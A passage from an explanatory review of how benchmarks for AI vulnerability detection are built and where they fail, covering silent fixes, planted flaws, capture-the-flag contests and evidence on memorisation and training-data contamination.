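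Both tasks require a model to understand what an attacker controls and which rules the rest of the program enforces. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 flaws in application logic. One of them lets an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator's account. In 35% of the failed attempts, the agent hadn't worked out who should be allowed to do what. A model with this weakness would probably struggle to recognise fixes for such flaws too. Research on silent fixes may therefore help explain why models miss flaws, even though it can't predict how often they will.

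### Security-relevant or exploitable?

After finding a silent fix, a dataset builder still has to decide whether the old code was vulnerable. Loose and colleagues give an example from Varnish Cache, a program that stores copies of web pages so they load faster. A developer corrected a call to `memset`, which fills a block of memory with a chosen value. The old call covered too few bytes, so the end of the block kept its previous contents.

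A mistake like this can leak private data or make a program act on old values. Here, however, the program overwrote the whole block before every use, so the leftover bytes never mattered. The change is security-relevant because it corrects a pattern that is often dangerous, but the commit is labeled "vulnerability fix" even though the old code wasn't exploitable.

If a builder used that label to mark the old function as vulnerable, a detector that correctly judged the mistake harmless would lose a point. Such cases are common among fixes without a CVE, since only 28.8% of those labels were right under the strict definition, compared with 66.7% under the broad one.

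Adding these commits may also make training worse. When Loose and colleagues added fixes from other advisories and similar sources to Qwen3-Coder-Next's CVE-linked training data, its miss rate on the same test rose from 81% to 85%. It reached 90% when they also added commits labelled by automated tools. The rate fell again only when they used the full collection, which includes more CVE-linked fixes in other languages. These results come from a single split of the data, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

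A benchmark builder who excludes every fix that looks harmless will also make mistakes, because it can be hard to tell whether a bug is exploitable, as the Linux kernel documentation describes. Later changes can also make a harmless bug dangerous. If Varnish's developers had removed the step that overwrites the block, the short `memset` call might have mattered.

Loose and colleagues think both kinds of fix are worth detecting, and that which kind to detect should depend on how the detections will be used. An automatic updater can install any security-relevant change with little downside, but experts should be alerted only to flaws that someone could exploit. They ask researchers to state which definition their labels use.

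Whether a flaw is exploitable also matters for benchmarks that run the program. Fuzzing had often found the unexploitable flaws behind the model's false alarms, and it is also the source of the tasks in CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E. An agent that succeeds at one of these tasks has triggered a memory error, but an attacker may not be able to exploit it.

### Planted flaws and hacking contests

Some benchmarks don't take their labels from commits. For DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, experts wrote flaws by hand to resemble real ones and placed them in real programs, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair. *SoK* (2026), a study of the final, describes systems from seven teams working on 53 such projects for about 143 hours. The organisers knew where the planted flaws were, so identifying them didn't depend on how well the original developers had documented their own fixes.

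The competition's organizers knew which flaws they had planned, but they couldn't know about every other flaw in the programs. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the rules gave credit for unplanned flaws that a system demonstrated with a working input, but not for flaws in the baseline source code.

*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) builds its benchmark by inserting flaws into code from GitHub and assumes that the original code had none. If a detector reports a real flaw that was already there, the benchmark counts it as a false positive. Inserting flaws makes the "vulnerable" labels more reliable, but the "safe" code can still contain hidden vulnerabilities.

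Planted flaws may also be unrealistic. *Beyond Single Bugs* warns that models might detect a sudden change in coding style instead of the flaw itself. In the data used by *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), only about 4% of the artificial candidates failed in the same way as real Java vulnerabilities.

Some synthetic tests give away the answer. In *OpenAnt*, a paper on their company's flaw-finding tool, Korda and Evron (2026) criticise the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of more than 80,000 synthetic test cases. Its file names include the type of flaw, as in "CWE89_SQL_Injection", so a model can identify the type without reading the code.

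In capture-the-flag contests, players break into a purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Retrieving the text proves they succeeded, so the organisers don't need commit records. But as *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out, players typically know which machine to attack and that it has a flaw, and nobody is defending it. Contest results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would raise false alarms on safe code.

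Many contest problems are also too easy for current models. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites a February 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges.

In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) use real programs but don't need a list of flaws. They fuzz C and C++ programs and record inputs that reach a branch (one outcome of a decision in the code) that had not been executed before. An agent then has to write its own input that reaches the same branch. The recorded input, which is hidden from the agent, proves that the task is possible.

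The best model reached 55% of the 60 target branches when it could check how close its inputs came. Reaching a branch is an important skill for finding flaws, but a model can do it without recognising that the code there is unsafe. In a separate 12-hour test, five models found 13 confirmed bugs. *SWE-Test* lists these bugs but scores the models on how much new code they reached, because nobody knows how many bugs the programs contain.

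### Has the model already seen the fix?

A silent fix may still be in a model's training data. If that data included the image library's repository, it may have contained `read_title` both with and without the length check. The model could then draw on a comparison that a human reading only the old version can't make.

Loose and colleagues distinguish three ways a model's training data can overlap with a test: it may contain the project's code, the commit being tested, or information about the flaw from advisories, bug trackers and mailing lists. Without an advisory, the model has fewer descriptions of the flaw to learn from, but the code and the commit are still public.

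Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly replied with the correct CVE or commit identifier when given only a diff, without web access or other tools. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The model had evidently learned something about these fixes during training, so the paper treats the results of large generative models as an upper bound on what those models could do without such knowledge.

Yet two benchmarks showed no significant difference in success rates between flaws disclosed before and after a model's training cutoff. The table's first three rows come from CyberGym-E2E, where Shi and colleagues counted the repair of any flaw as a success. The others come from the reproduction task in *CyberGym*. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true success rates were equal.

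| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% | 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0.77 |

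These results are consistent with what Loose and colleagues saw. A diff is a strong cue, and a model can name a CVE from memory alone. The agents in the table received no diff and had to produce an input that crashed the program, which they couldn't do just by remembering that a CVE exists.

The comparisons could also miss a real effect because they include few recent flaws. For GPT-5.2, the percentages and p-values are consistent with 6 successes in 46 later tasks. A rough 95% confidence interval for the drop in success rate runs from −2 to 19 percentage points, so memorisation could account for none of the model's earlier successes or for most of them. For GPT-4.1, with 142 later tasks, the interval runs from about 0 to 8 points.

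A third comparison had mixed results. Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, tested five models on 100 flaws in open-source Java projects, divided by whether the CVE appeared before 2023. Two models had significantly lower recall on the 19 later flaws, with GPT-4o falling from 80% to 58% and o3-mini from 73% to 47%. The other three showed no significant difference. The split was rough because every model's training data ran to at least October 2023.

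The disclosure date is also a poor guide to what a model's training data contains. Dozono and colleagues point out that the vulnerable code may be older than the training cutoff even if the CVE is newer. A silent fix may also predate the cutoff. If a developer commits a fix in March, the training data ends in April and the advisory appears in May, the flaw falls in the "after" group although the training data may include the fix.

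Older and newer flaws may also differ in difficulty. In *JavaVulBench* (2026), the four strongest commercial models scored higher on the flaws least likely to be in their training data. The paper suggests that the older flaws were harder, which could hide a benefit from memorisation.

### Experiments that change what a model can recognise

Changing the cues in a test gives clearer evidence than sorting its items by date. Yang, Xu and colleagues removed product names, version numbers and other identifying details from AnonVul's programs but kept the rules that made each flaw a flaw. They then restored the names for 20 of the 132 flaws and compared the results of six agent systems, each tested with and without the source code.

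The agents found the flaw in 51 of 240 attempts (21.25%) with the names hidden and in 98 of 240 (40.83%) with the names visible. For the file server Copyparty, successes rose from 2 of 12 to 12 of 12.

Not all of this gain comes from remembered answers. Agents referred to past vulnerabilities in 24.2% of the attempts with product names, but a name can also help an agent recall how a product normally works, which a human tester would know too. Recognising a product sometimes misled the agents. When Kimi K2.6 recognised the code-hosting software Gitea, it pursued unrelated old flaws and missed the one in the test.

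Deliberate contamination can have a larger effect. For *RustMizan* (2026), researchers trained several open models on the test data, which raised their scores. Altering the code then removed up to 71.2 points of the gain in their scores for locating vulnerable lines. But it removed only part of the advantage, because the contaminated Qwen models remained good at deciding whether code was vulnerable. *BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) also found that overlap between training and test data inflated scores, and that the gain disappeared on records outside the overlap.

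Other studies found that having a CVE in the training data had little effect. In *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), models did no measurably better on CVEs that appeared in their training data, apparently because the data didn't contain the vulnerable function used in the test. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, 2026) found an unexpectedly low memorisation advantage on CVEfixes across eight open code models. A CVE's presence in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised the answer to a particular test item.

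### Could silent fixes make a less memorised test?

Dozono and colleagues came close to testing this with flaws from Teamscale, a commercial program with more than 1.7 million lines of code. Teamscale is closed-source and its developers don't record its security flaws as CVEs, so neither the code nor the fixes should be in a public model's training data. They tested whether the same five models could find the methods (functions within a class) that developers had changed to repair each flaw.

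Average precision was 56% on the 100 flaws from open-source projects and 34% on the 35 from Teamscale, a closed-source program. F1 was about 20 points lower on Teamscale. Memorisation could explain the gap, but Teamscale may also be harder to analyse. It had a larger share of access control flaws, though that doesn't explain the whole difference, since average F1 on those flaws alone was 27 points lower. With only one closed-source program, the study can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of the program's other features.

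Silent fixes in open-source projects would test memorisation less thoroughly, because their code is public. But fewer write-ups would describe the flaws, and benchmark builders wouldn't have to wait for CVEs, which could greatly increase the small supply of recent test items. If builders chose fixes committed after a model's training cutoff, its training data could include the flawed code but not the repair.

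Benchmark builders would also have to hide the fix during the test. An agent given a repository's full history might find the later commit that fixes the flaw. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) identifies incomplete removal of this history and unrestricted internet access as problems in several existing benchmarks.

Labels for silent fixes would need more checking than labels for CVE-linked fixes, because many unannounced fixes only harden code that nobody could attack. If a language model selected the fixes, the test would favour flaws that models recognise easily. If a detector scored lower on silently fixed flaws than on announced ones, that wouldn't prove it had memorised the announced ones, since Irsan and colleagues found that the two groups contain different types of flaw.

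Publishing the test would disclose the silent fixes. Attackers could use a public list of exploitable flaws without advisories to choose which old versions to target, so the builders should first report the flaws and give users time to update. Later models could train on the advisories and the test once both were public. Keeping the test private would keep it useful for longer, but outsiders couldn't check its labels.
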